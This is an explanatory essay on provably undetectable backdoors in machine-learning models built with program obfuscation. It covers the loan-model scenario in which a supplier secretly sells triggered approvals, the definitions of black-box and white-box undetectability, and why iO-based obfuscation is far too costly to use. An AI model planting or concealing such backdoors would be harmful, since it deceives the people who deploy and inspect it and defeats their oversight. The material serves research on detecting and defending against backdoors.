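# Undetectable backdoors built with program obfuscation, and why they are too large to use

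## Backdoors, circuits and obfuscation

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a change that makes the model behave differently on inputs containing a secret pattern, called the trigger, but leaves its behavior on all other inputs the same. Security researchers have built such backdoors for years, mostly by trial and error. Cryptographers took up the subject later and wanted to prove whether someone can hide a backdoor so well that no feasible examination of the model would find it. Much of their answer relies on program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how.

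The usual example is a bank that hires an outside consultancy to build a model for judging loan applications. In the version Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) describe in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, the bank tests the model on past applications, finds it accurate and starts using it. The consultancy then secretly sells "guaranteed approval" by telling paying applicants how to make small changes to a salary or an address so that the model approves the loan, whatever it would otherwise have decided. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) told the story first, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, with a supplier called Snoogle.

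The simplest way to build this is with a password. The model approves any application whose lowest-order digits contain the password, and otherwise decides as usual. An applicant who earns 48,200 might write 48,213, and no clerk would notice. A secure password would be longer than that. One of 128 bits fills about 39 decimal digits, so the consultancy would have to spread it over many fields, or over numbers stored to many decimal places. Even if the bank tested a billion random applications a second for a billion years, its chance of hitting a 128-bit password would be about one in ten trillion.

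Kalavasis and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the scheme. Anyone who looks inside the model finds the password, and anyone who learns the password can use it on any application.

A crude backdoor barely affects a model's accuracy, size or speed, but anyone who looks inside the model can easily find it. The remaining question is whether someone can add behaviour that stays hidden even from a person who has every weight, without making the model less accurate, larger or slower. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that obfuscation can hide a backdoor, but the resulting model is too large to use.

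### What "undetectable" means

Most later work uses the definitions of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, produces the altered model and a secret key. The second, Activate, takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ on which the altered model gives the answer its maker wants. In the version that Kalavasis and colleagues use, "nearby" means that no coordinate of x moves by more than a fixed amount γ. For example, if salaries up to 1,000,000 are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.0001, Activate can change a salary by at most 100.

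Whether a backdoor counts as hidden depends on how much work the examiner can do. Cryptographers allow the examiner any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of its input. For an input of size n, this includes an algorithm that takes n³ steps but not one that takes 2^n. At n = 100, the first takes a million steps and the second about 10^30.

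The most important size here is the security parameter, λ, which sets how hard a scheme is to break. An attack takes about 2^λ steps, and λ is usually between about 100 and 128. Raising λ from 127 to 128 doubles the attacker's work but barely changes the honest user's.

An examiner can always guess the key by luck, so the definitions allow a negligible chance of success. A chance is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/λ^c for every fixed power c. So 1/2^λ is negligible and 1/λ^10 isn't. Kalavasis and colleagues also list 1/n^(log log n) as negligible. At n = 128, with logarithms to base 2, it is about one in 800,000, which is far larger than the non-negligible 1/n^10, at about one in 10^21. Both "polynomial" and "negligible" describe what happens as the numbers grow without limit, so neither determines how large a quantity is at a particular size.

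Computational indistinguishability puts these pieces together. Take two random processes, P and Q, that each produce some object. They are indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time algorithm A that outputs 0 or 1,

|Pr[A(object from P) = 1] − Pr[A(object from Q) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) stands for some negligible function. Suppose the object is a record of 100,000 coin tosses. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time is easy to tell from a fair one, because A can count the heads. If the coin's bias is only 2^−128, counting needs something like 2^256 tosses, and no efficient examiner gets that far.

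A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honest one by querying them. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart even when given the full architecture and weights. These names refer to the detector's access to the model, though elsewhere in the security literature they often refer to the attacker's. The password in the loan model passes the black-box test because finding it by queries means guessing 128 bits, but it fails the white-box test immediately. *Backdoors in ML Models*, MIT lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), also gives the detector the training data.

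Both definitions compare the altered model with the one an honest supplier would have delivered. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that if the backdoor made the model less accurate, measuring accuracy would expose it. The same reasoning applies to size and speed once the detector can see the weights, so a white-box undetectable backdoor cannot make the model noticeably bigger or slower than the honest one. Any substantial increase in size or running time must therefore come from the honest procedure, which also obfuscates the model in the construction of Kalavasis and colleagues.

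Goldwasser and colleagues ask for one more property, which concerns the consultancy's business more than its secrecy. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one without the key. The password fails this test because one customer can copy the digits onto a friend's application. The formal definition compares two attackers. One has only the model. The other can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as it has time for, and must then produce a triggered input that it was not given. Non-replicability means that the second attacker's chance of success exceeds the first's by at most a negligible amount. The definition uses a comparison because ordinary models often have inputs that a tiny change will flip, even without a backdoor, and an attacker might stumble on one. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use a simpler condition, under which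 an attacker with only the model cannot find any triggered input.

### Circuits, generators and signatures

Proofs about obfuscation usually treat a program as a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Because a circuit has no loops and takes inputs of one fixed length, its size also measures the work of running it. Checking a 128-bit password that the designer has wired in takes at most 128 NOT gates and 127 AND gates, plus a few more to override the answer. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes more gates than that, and a neural network does an enormous number of multiplications, so the crude backdoor adds very little to the network's size.

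Two cryptographic tools improve on the password. The first is a pseudorandom generator (PRG), a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. The generator used here turns λ bits into 2λ bits. With λ = 128, there are 2^128 seeds and 2^256 possible strings, so at most one string in 2^128 has a seed, and a string drawn at random almost certainly has none. Someone can therefore choose a string and write a program that unlocks only when given its seed, and nobody else can efficiently find out whether that seed exists.

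The second tool is the digital signature. The signer holds a secret key, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, even someone who has collected signatures on many messages of their choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new one. In the loan model, the leading digits of an application can serve as the message and the trailing digits as the signature. A triggered application then works only for that applicant, because its trailing digits are not a valid signature for an application with a different salary. Goldwasser and colleagues used signatures this way to build a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable.

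Both tools exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Obfuscation requires considerably stronger assumptions.

### The ideal that cannot exist

Programmers have long scrambled code by hand, but cryptographers wanted a guarantee that the scrambling works. The natural one is that an obfuscated program should act as a "virtual black box", meaning that whatever anyone can efficiently compute from its code, they could also efficiently compute by feeding inputs to the program and reading the outputs. With such a tool, someone who had a fast method for factoring numbers could sell a code-breaking program that uses it without revealing the method. A vendor could also turn a secret-key cipher into a public-key one by publishing the obfuscated encryption program.

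In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no general obfuscator of this kind exists. Their argument relies on the fact that someone who holds a program, unlike someone who can only query it, can give it as input to another program.

Suppose α and β are secret random strings, each k bits long. Program C outputs β when its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Obfuscation preserves what programs do, so someone who holds obfuscated copies of both can feed C to D and will always get 1. If C is replaced by a program Z that outputs only zeros, D returns 0 unless β happens to be all zeros. The holder can therefore easily tell C from Z. Someone limited to queries would see C and Z behave identically until they guessed one of the secret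 strings among 2^k possibilities, so the obfuscated code leaks a fact that queries don't reveal.

Joining C and D into one program, with an extra input bit that selects which one to run, turns this into an impossibility for single programs. Circuits require an extra step, because a circuit's input length is fixed and the obfuscated C may be too long for D to take as input. Barak and colleagues therefore have D supply an encrypted α and perform single gate operations on encrypted bits. The holder can then evaluate C gate by gate without seeing α.

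The result holds even when the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, and even when the aim is to hide a single bit. Under standard assumptions, it also covers constant-depth circuits made of threshold gates, which work much like the neurons of a simple neural network, so keeping the programs shallow doesn't avoid the problem. But C and D are contrived. The theorem rules out a single obfuscator that works for every program, and many useful programs might still be hidden well.

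### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The proof depends on functions that give themselves away through any program that computes them, however that program came to be written. A weaker guarantee can simply tolerate such leaks. The 2001 paper announced two weaker definitions, and the full text, which Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012) published in a journal eleven years later, spells them out. The one that mattered is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. In the form that Kalavasis and colleagues use, an obfuscator iO takes λ and a circuit C and meets these conditions:

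- The new circuit gives the same output as C on every input.
- If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and agree on every input, then iO(λ, C₀) and iO(λ, C₁) are computationally indistinguishable.
- On a circuit of M gates, iO runs in time polynomial in M and λ.

The formulas NOT (a AND b) and (NOT a) OR (NOT b) compute the same function, but the first uses two gates and the second uses three. If we pad the first with an idle gate so that the sizes match, then obfuscate both with iO, no efficient algorithm can tell which result came from which formula. iO hides how a circuit computes its function, but it does not hide anything that follows from the function itself. It also gives no direct guarantee about two circuits that differ on even one input. An honest model and a backdoored one differ on triggered inputs, so iO alone does not guarantee that they are indistinguishable, and the construction needs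 the PRG for that.

Barak and colleagues showed that this guarantee, though it looks weak, is in one sense as good as any. Suppose another obfuscator, O′, hides a fact about C. Running iO on O′(C) keeps the fact hidden, since anyone holding O′(C) could run iO on it themselves. O′(C) computes the same function as C padded to the same length, so iO gives indistinguishable results on the two. Running iO on the padded C therefore hides the fact as well. Barak's later survey, *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, reports that iO recovers many, but not all, of the applications people had wanted from virtual black boxes.

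Without the third condition, iO is trivial to achieve. An obfuscator could publish the circuit's truth table, which lists its outputs on all 2^n possible inputs. Two circuits that compute the same function have the same table, so even an examiner with unlimited time cannot tell which one it came from. With ten input bits, the table has 1,024 rows. A loan application with twenty fields of 32 bits each has 640 input bits, so its table would have more than 10^192 rows, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Barak and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem is about programs of reasonable length, note that with no limit on size the table would even pass as a virtual black box, provided the party making queries also had time to request every row.

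A second trivial obfuscator lists all circuits of the same size as C in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. The result is no bigger than C, but no one knows how to find it without a search that takes exponential time. The lecture notes *Program Obfuscation* point out that if P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly, this search would be fast and iO would exist, but one-way functions and most of cryptography, which depends on them, would not.

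So secrecy is easy to achieve, and the difficulty is keeping the size and running time tolerable. In theory, even a slight saving is enough: another set of notes, *IO Construction*, shows how to build full iO from any obfuscator whose running time and output size grow like 2^((1−ε)n) for some constant ε above zero, given one-way functions and strong enough security assumptions. With ε = 0.01, the loan model's table would only have to shrink from 2^640 rows to about 2^634.

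"Full" here means polynomial, and the definition sets no limit on the exponent. An obfuscator that took M × λ^10 steps would satisfy it. At λ = 128, λ^10 is about 10^21, so a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 37,000 years per gate.

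## The first general obfuscators and what they cost to run, 2013 to 2018

For twelve years after Barak and colleagues defined iO, nobody had a plausible way to achieve it in polynomial time for general programs. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) gave the first candidate. Its method turns a program into a long product of matrices, scrambles the matrices so that only complete products are meaningful, and hides every matrix entry in a form that still allows multiplication. Each step makes the program bigger, and the increases multiply.

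### From a formula to a product of matrices

The method starts from a Boolean formula, a circuit in which each gate's output feeds at most one other gate. The formula's depth, d, is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that a simple kind of program, called a branching program, can compute any formula of depth d in at most 4^d steps. Each step reads one input bit and, depending on its value, rearranges five objects in one of two ways. The output is 0 if the objects end up in their original order and 1 if they end up in one particular other order.

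For x₁ AND x₂, take two rearrangements α and β, each of which moves all five objects round in a single cycle. The program has four steps:

1. If x₁ = 1, apply α. Otherwise do nothing.
2. If x₂ = 1, apply β. Otherwise do nothing.
3. If x₁ = 1, undo α. Otherwise do nothing.
4. If x₂ = 1, undo β. Otherwise do nothing.

If either bit is 0, the other bit's moves are undone and the objects return to their places. If both bits are 1, β comes between α and its reversal, so the objects end up in different places. With α = (1 2 3 4 5) and β = (1 3 5 4 2), applying the permutations from left to right gives the cycle (1 3 2 5 4).

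That result is again a single cycle of five, so after some relabelling the four-step program can replace α or β in a larger one. The formula (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₃ AND x₄) therefore takes 4 × 4 = 16 steps, and each further level of AND gates multiplies the length by four. NOT gates add no steps. Checking a 16-bit password takes four levels of AND gates and 256 steps, and a 128-bit password takes seven levels and 16,384 steps. At depth 50 the bound is about 10^30 steps. Garg and colleagues therefore use this method only on shallow formulas, whose depth grows like the logarithm of λ.

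A 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones can represent each rearrangement, so every step becomes a pair of matrices, one for each value of the input bit. To run the program, the user picks the matrix in each pair that matches the input bit and multiplies the chosen matrices in order.

### Scrambling the matrices

Anyone can read a list of such matrices, so Garg and colleagues next apply a trick that Joe Kilian had published in 1988. The obfuscator chooses random invertible matrices R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, and replaces the matrix Aᵢ in step i with Rᵢ₋₁AᵢRᵢ⁻¹. Neighbouring random matrices cancel when the user multiplies:

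(R₀A₁R₁⁻¹)(R₁A₂R₂⁻¹) = R₀A₁A₂R₂⁻¹.

An attacker could still cheat by multiplying only part of the sequence for two different inputs and comparing the results, which would reveal whether the two computations pass through the same intermediate state. The attacker could also treat x₁ as 1 in step 1 and as 0 in step 3, which would run a computation that the original program never performs.

To block partial products, Garg and colleagues place each 5 × 5 matrix in the corner of a larger one and put random numbers down the rest of the diagonal. They supply a vector for each end of the sequence, and these vectors remove the random numbers only from a complete product. To block mixed inputs, they multiply the matrices by random scalars and add a dummy program made of identity matrices. The scalars in the two programs have matching products whenever the user gives each input bit the same value every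 time the program reads it. The user gets the output by comparing the two programs' results.

For a program of n steps, the enlarged matrices have 4n + 15 rows and as many columns. Garg and colleagues chose this size as a safety margin and knew of no attack on much smaller matrices. The four-step AND program and its dummy now have 16 matrices with 15,376 entries in total, and the 16-bit password check has about 1.1 billion entries.

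### Hiding the entries

An attacker could still undo some of the scrambling with other algebra, such as inverting the matrices, so the last step hides each matrix entry in a graded encoding. Anyone can add and multiply the hidden numbers without learning them, but each encoding carries a tag that limits which others it can combine with. A public test reveals whether a hidden number is zero, but it works only on a result that has the full set of tags. A user who multiplies the right matrices in the right order gets such a result and can apply the test to learn the program's output.

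Most implementations used a graded encoding that Coron, Lepoint and Tibouchi published in 2013, known as CLT13. It works with remainders modulo a large number q, which is the product of many secret primes. In simplified form, an encoding of a number m is a number u that satisfies, for each secret prime p,

u ≡ (r·g + m) / z (mod p),

where g is a small secret prime, r is small random noise and z is a random mask that depends on the tag. Multiplying two encodings multiplies their numerators, so the numerators' lengths in bits add up. If a numerator outgrows p, the hidden value is lost. The obfuscator must therefore make p long enough at the start for every multiplication the program will need.

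The first implementation, by a group at the University of Maryland, shows how much space this takes. In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014) had to multiply 18 encodings for a 16-bit password check with λ = 52, one for each of 16 matrices and two end vectors. They allowed 106 bits for each encoding, or 1,908 bits in all, and further margins brought each prime to 2,124 bits. The number of primes has to grow with their length to prevent a known lattice attack, and this case needed 12,107 primes. A single matrix entry, originally a 0 or a 1, therefore took up 12,107 × 2,124 bits, which is about 25.7 million bits, or 3.2 megabytes.

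The size of each encoding grows roughly with the square of the program's length. If the Maryland group had used these encodings with the matrices of the 2013 design, the 256-step password check would have taken up about 600 petabytes, with 1.1 billion entries of about 540 megabytes each.

Garg and colleagues extended their method beyond shallow formulas by using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The obfuscator publishes the program encrypted under two different keys. The user runs both encrypted copies on an input and records every intermediate value. A small program then checks the record and decrypts one of the two results. Only this small program has to be obfuscated with the matrix method. The second key is needed for the security proof, which switches the small program from one decryption key to the other without changing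 what the program computes. Garg and colleagues described their construction as "likely too inefficient for most practical problems".

### A 16-bit password in 31 gigabytes

The Maryland group made the method feasible for tiny programs by leaving out the homomorphic encryption and replacing Barrington's construction with a more efficient conversion proposed by Ananth, Gupta and colleagues. In this conversion, joining two formulas with an AND gate adds the lengths of their branching programs. A 16-bit password check then takes 16 steps instead of 256, with matrices of 18 rows.

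Their test programs were point functions, which output 1 on a single secret input and 0 on all others. At the Crypto conference in August 2014, they reported that obfuscating a 16-bit point function took about 7 hours on a 32-core machine and produced 31 GB of data. Running the obfuscated program on one input took about 3 hours. They described this on a slide as "almost nearly practical".

The revised paper by Apon and colleagues gives a similar obfuscation time of about 6.5 hours but an evaluation time of only 11 minutes. Its conclusion still has older figures of 9 hours and 3.3 hours. They chose λ = 52 as the smallest value worth testing, well below the usual 100 to 128. An 8-bit point function took 17 minutes to obfuscate and filled 1.75 GB, so doubling the password's length from 8 to 16 bits made the obfuscated program about 18 times larger.

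The faster evaluation came from an attack on the Maryland group's obfuscated program. In their talk, the group had invited cryptographers to find the secret input of a 14-bit point function, obfuscated with λ = 60 and posted online as a 25 GB file. Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues (2014) reported in *Point Obviouscation* that the original software needed 245 minutes per input on a PC, so trying all 16,384 inputs would have taken 7.6 years. They cut the time per input to under five minutes, mainly by multiplying a vector by each matrix in turn instead of multiplying whole matrices together, and by keeping the intermediate numbers small. A first search on 20 PCs took 23 hours. They then reused partial products among inputs that share some bits, and in October 2014 a second search found the answer, 11000101100100, in 19 minutes on 21 PCs.

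This attack left the CLT13 encodings intact. With only 16,384 possible secrets, the slowness of the program had been the main thing protecting them, and that turned out to be a matter of inefficient software. A longer password would have stopped the search, but it would also have made the program enormous. Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues (2015), in *Bad directions in cryptographic hash functions*, work out that an n-bit point function in this scheme has 2n matrices of (n + 2)² entries, each of about

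4((λ + 1)(n + 4) + 2)² log₂ λ bits.

With λ = 60, the obfuscated check for a password of more than 36 bits does not fit on a 2-terabyte disk. By the same formula, the loan model's 128-bit password check, which has at most 255 gates before obfuscation, would take up about 4.4 petabytes at λ = 128, with a gigabyte for each matrix entry.

Bernstein and colleagues also point out that ordinary password hashing does this job with a few dozen bytes. Apon and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose point functions because these were the most interesting programs they could handle, and their obfuscator accepts any formula.

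### Larger programs, with restrictions

Three later projects got further, each with a different limit. In 2016 Lewi, Malozemoff and colleagues built *5Gen*, a framework that compiles a high-level program into an optimized matrix branching program. They used it to obfuscate an 80-bit point function, but more complicated functions grow exponentially when converted into branching programs.

*5Gen-C* (Carmer, Malozemoff and Raykova, 2017) ran circuits directly on encoded inputs instead of using branching programs. Each encoding holds several hidden values. One is used for the real computation, and the others are random check values that cancel at the end only if the user has evaluated the intended circuit.

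In this approach, the computation required depends less on the number of gates than on how many encodings are multiplied together, called the degree. Adding two values gives the larger of their degrees, while multiplying them gives the sum, so the degree can double with every level of multiplication. Carmer and colleagues therefore tested a low-degree pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and produces outputs that look random to anyone without it. The function had 12 input bits, a 64-bit key and 62,227 gates, but needed products of only 33 encodings.

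The standard cipher AES was too large to obfuscate. A single round, out of ten, needed products of 128 encodings, and two rounds needed products of more than 2,000. Even the 12-bit function failed when its key grew to 128 bits. The obfuscation finished, but the evaluation ran out of memory on a machine with 2 terabytes.

Carmer and colleagues could also make the obfuscated program smaller by accepting slower evaluation. For a function with 8 input bits and a 128-bit key, one way of encoding the input gave a 121 GB program that took 4.9 minutes to evaluate, and another gave a 13 GB program that took 29 minutes.

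Also in 2017, Halevi, Halevi and colleagues, in *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding*, tried a newer graded encoding, GGH15, which hides a whole matrix at once instead of one entry at a time. This allowed branching programs with 100 states, compared with five in Barrington's construction. Such a program can check whether an 80-bit input contains any of 100 forbidden strings. They left out the random scalars that protect against mixed inputs, because including them would have increased all the parameters by a factor of at least several hundred. Their obfuscator is therefore secure only for read-once programs, which read each part of the input in a single step. Barrington's program for x₁ AND x₂ is not read-once, because it reads each bit twice.

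| Implementation | Program | λ | Time to obfuscate | Size | Memory to obfuscate | Evaluation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apon and colleagues, revised | 16-bit point function | 52 | 6.5 hours | 31 GB | 41 GB | 11 minutes |
| Carmer and colleagues | Pseudorandom function, 12 input bits | 80 | 3.7 hours | 120 GB | 270 GB | 67 minutes |
| Halevi and colleagues | Read-once program, 80 input bits, 100 states | 80 | 23 days | 9 TB | 400 GB | under 25 minutes |

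For the programs with short inputs, the trivial obfuscator, which publishes a truth table, would have worked far better. The 12-bit pseudorandom function has 4,096 possible inputs and 12 output bits, so its table fits in 6 kilobytes, about a twenty-millionth of the obfuscated circuit's size. A table for the 16-bit point function takes 8 kilobytes. Only the programs with 80-bit inputs, a point function and a read-once program, had too many possible inputs for a table. The experiments are still useful for measuring how the general method scales, but none of them obfuscated a program that was complicated and also had too many possible inputs for a computer to list.

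Halevi and colleagues did not expect any implementation of the schemes then known to handle much larger programs than theirs.

### Attacks on the encodings

Despite the computing resources they required, these obfuscators had uncertain security. Garg and colleagues had relied on a new hardness assumption. They supported it with a proof in an idealized model where attackers can only combine matrices in permitted ways, but real attackers can also study the numbers themselves.

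The zero test is the weak point. When a hidden number is zero, the test in CLT13 produces a value much smaller than q. The value has not wrapped around the modulus, so it gives the attacker an exact equation involving the noise and the secret primes. Enough of these equations can reveal the secrets. In November 2014, Cheon, Han and colleagues used encodings of zero to completely break the main security assumption behind CLT13. Bernstein and colleagues note that obfuscated point functions did not supply the encodings of zero this attack needed.

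Carmer and colleagues describe a later attack by Coron and others that broke a previous circuit obfuscator over CLT13, though only for a circuit that multiplies an odd number of inputs together. In 2017 Coron and others extended the attacks to branching-program obfuscators over CLT13. Carmer and colleagues also used CLT13. They argued, without proof, that the attacks exploit structure in the obfuscated function and that a pseudorandom function has too little of it for them to work.

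The other two encodings also had security problems. GGH13, which Garg, Gentry and Halevi built from ideal lattices, had a known weakness from the start, and the 2013 obfuscator avoided it by not publishing certain encodings. Further attacks led cryptographers to design an obfuscator in 2016 that computes a pseudorandom function alongside the real program, which blocked all the attacks known then. For GGH15, Halevi and colleagues cite a break of a key-exchange protocol and a quantum attack on obfuscators. The quantum attack targets the scalars that prevent mixed inputs. Their own program has no such scalars, so the attack doesn't apply to it. Obfuscators with security proofs based on better-studied assumptions came only later.

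### A narrower class of programs

An obfuscator can be much faster if it only has to handle one simple type of program. *Implementing Conjunction Obfuscation under Entropic Ring LWE* (Cousins, Di Crescenzo and colleagues, 2018) describes an obfuscator for conjunctions, which compare some positions of the input with fixed values and ignore the rest. The pattern 1∗∗0, for example, accepts any four-bit input that starts with 1 and ends with 0. Obfuscating a 64-bit conjunction took 6.7 hours, about as long as the general obfuscators took in their smaller tests, but evaluating it took 2.5 seconds, about 1,600 times faster than evaluating the obfuscated 12-bit pseudorandom function.

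This obfuscator needs fewer resources because everyone knows that the program is a conjunction. It only has to hide which positions matter and what values they must have, so it needs no machinery for arbitrary circuits. It still relies on GGH15 encodings, but conjunctions are simple enough that cryptographers could prove the scheme secure, assuming that a variant of learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors.

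The password check in the loan model is a conjunction, so an obfuscator of this type could hide the password from a bank that inspects the model. But the bank would still see an obfuscated check attached to the network, and an honest model would not have one. To make the backdoored and honest models look alike, the supplier must also obfuscate the network, which is far more complex than a conjunction.

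## Where the cost of provably secure obfuscation comes from

A supplier who obfuscates a whole network also needs assurance that nobody can undo it, and graded encodings gave none. In 2015 cryptographers began building iO from functional encryption (FE) instead, and in 2020 this led to a construction proven secure under well-studied assumptions. The construction takes polynomial time, but it repeatedly runs encryption algorithms inside other encrypted computations, and the overheads multiply.

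### One encryption for every input bit

In functional encryption, the owner of a master key can issue a key for a chosen function f. Someone who applies that key to an encrypted message m learns f(m) and nothing else about m, whereas an ordinary decryption key reveals the whole message. For example, a hospital could encrypt its patient records and give a researcher a key that reveals only the patients' average age.

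A functional key works only on messages that somebody has encrypted, whereas an obfuscated program has to work on any input its user chooses. Nobody could encrypt all the inputs in advance, because a loan application of 640 bits has 2^640 possible values. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Compact Functional Encryption* (Ananth and Jain, 2015) and *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Functional Encryption* (Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan, 2015) solve this problem by using functional encryption to produce new encryptions as the user needs them.

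In simplified form, the obfuscator publishes one ciphertext and n + 1 functional keys. The ciphertext contains the program C and an empty list of input bits. To run C on an input x, the user does the following:

1. Apply the first key to the ciphertext. This produces two new ciphertexts. Both contain C, but one has the bit 0 added to its list and the other has the bit 1.
2. Keep the ciphertext that matches the first bit of x, and apply the next key to it to add the second bit.
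3. Carry on until the list contains all n bits.
4. Apply the last key, which reveals C(x).

For the input 101, the user starts with an encryption of C alone and derives encryptions of C with 1, then 10, then 101, and the last key gives C(101). The possible ciphertexts form a tree with 2^n leaves, but the obfuscator makes only the root, and the user follows only one path.

Ananth and Jain describe the process as adding inputs to a function one at a time. They start with a scheme whose keys work on a single ciphertext and turn it into one whose keys work on two, then three, and so on. The obfuscator can then encrypt C once and encrypt both possible values of every input bit, which comes to 1,281 ciphertexts for the loan application. The user picks one ciphertext for each bit. Combining them still means decrypting one ciphertext to create another that holds more of the input.

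Every key except the last contains an encryption algorithm, because its function has to output ciphertexts. This could easily make the keys grow exponentially. Suppose that encrypting a message took twice as many gates as the function later applied to it. The key for bit 640 would then contain an encryption algorithm twice the size of the last key's function, the key for bit 639 would contain one twice as large again, and the first key would be about 2^640 times larger than the last.

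Ananth and Jain therefore require the encryption to be compact, meaning that encryption time depends only on λ and the message's length, not on the function's size or the length of its output. Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan show that a weaker condition is enough, in which the encryption circuit may grow with the function's size S, but more slowly than S. At the time, the only known compact schemes for general functions relied on iO. The 2015 results showed the two problems were equivalent, but cryptographers still had to solve one of them.

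Even with compact encryption, the user has to run the encryption algorithm inside a functional decryption once for every input bit, which is much slower than running it directly. If encryption needs λ³ gates and functional decryption takes λ³ steps per gate, then at λ = 100 each input bit takes 10^6 × 10^6 = 10^12 steps. A 640-bit application takes 6.4 × 10^14 steps before the user can use the last key to evaluate the loan model.

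Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) call these rounds a major source of inefficiency and propose a replacement in *Diamond iO*. They find that, for obfuscated pseudorandom functions with L input bits, the overhead of the rounds relative to decryption in the underlying scheme grows at least as fast as L⁵. For L = 640, L⁵ is about 10^14.

### Barely beating a truth table

With compact functional encryption still missing, cryptographers looked for something weaker that would also lead to iO. Lin, Pass and colleagues (2016), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation with non-trivial efficiency*, proposed an obfuscator that only slightly improves on publishing the program's truth table. Cryptographers call it XiO, for "exponentially efficient" iO, though its output is still exponentially large. For a circuit C with n input bits and one output bit, the obfuscated program may be as large as

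poly(λ, |C|) × 2^((1−α)n),

where |C| is the size of C and α is any constant above zero. The obfuscator may even take as long as it would to write out the full table, but the step from XiO to iO then needs LWE, and needs the obfuscator itself to be a circuit of limited depth.

*IO Construction* also uses a tree, but each node is a small obfuscated program that outputs the program below it, one bit at a time. The small program takes as input one bit of x, which selects the left or right branch, and the index of the bit to output. If the next program is s bits long, the index takes log₂ s bits, so the small program's truth table has only 2s rows.

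An obfuscator that published these tables would double the size at every level, so n levels would bring it back to 2^n. XiO reduces the 2s rows to K × (2s)^(1−α), where K is a factor that depends on λ and C. With α = 1/2 and K = 1,000, a program of 1,000 bits at the bottom of the tree leads to one of about 45,000 bits on the next level up, then 299,000, then 773,000. The size never passes 2 million bits, however many levels there are. Even a slight saving leads to full iO because it eventually offsets the doubling.

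A smaller advantage makes the program far larger. Its size levels off at roughly K^(1/α) times a further power of 2. With the same K and α = 0.1, the limit is about 5 × 10^32 bits. With α = 0.01, the program for a 640-bit input would take about 10^329 bits, which is larger than the truth table, with its roughly 5 × 10^192 rows. The program would be smaller than the table only for inputs longer than about 1,100 bits. The theorem covers all these cases equally, because each limit stays fixed as n grows.

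K is also unlikely to be as low as 1,000. Each small program has to compute a single bit of the next obfuscated program without redoing the whole obfuscation. For this, the obfuscator uses garbled circuits, which replace every gate, in this case every gate of the obfuscator itself, with a table of four encrypted keys. With 128-bit keys, each table takes at least 512 bits.

### A proof from four assumptions

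Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, finally completed the route, and published the result at a conference in 2021. All earlier constructions had needed new assumptions that their designers made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers had broken several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai proved that iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if four problems are hard. Cryptographers had already studied all four for other reasons:

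- In learning with errors (LWE), every linear equation contains a small random error.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN), in the version used here, also involves linear equations, but most of them are exactly right and a few have completely random errors. With ℓ secret numbers, the share of wrong equations is 1/ℓ^δ, for some δ between 0 and 1. If ℓ = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, one equation in 100 is wrong.
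- A local pseudorandom generator is a PRG in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, such as five. It has to stretch n bits to n^(1+τ) for some τ above zero. With τ = 0.1, a million-bit seed gives about 4 million bits.
- The SXDH assumption is about groups in which people can hide a number x by publishing g^x. It states that someone who sees g^x and g^y can't tell g^(xy) from a random element. The groups come in pairs with a bilinear map, which lets anyone multiply a number hidden in one group by a number hidden in the other, but only once.

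The limit of one multiplication is the main obstacle. Graded encodings allowed dozens of multiplications in a row, but attackers exploited that extra power. Bilinear maps have resisted attack much better, but they can only handle formulas of degree 2, in which each term multiplies at most two hidden numbers. To keep encryption compact, the scheme has to expand a short hidden seed into a much longer random-looking string, and the local generators that do this generally need a degree higher than 2.

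Earlier work had shown that a "structured-seed" generator would solve this. Its seed has a public part and a private part, and its output has degree 2 in the private part. Jain, Lin and Sahai build one from an ordinary local generator G with a seed σ. They publish a random matrix A and the vector

b = sA + e + σ,

where s is a list of secret numbers and e is the LPN error. If LPN is hard, b reveals nothing useful about σ. But e is zero in most positions, so b − sA agrees with σ almost everywhere. Applying G to b − sA therefore gives mostly correct output. If one position in 100 is wrong and each output bit depends on five positions, about 95 per cent of the output bits are certain to be right. The private seed includes corrections for the others, along with products of the secret numbers worked out in advance, so that one more multiplication is enough to finish the calculation.

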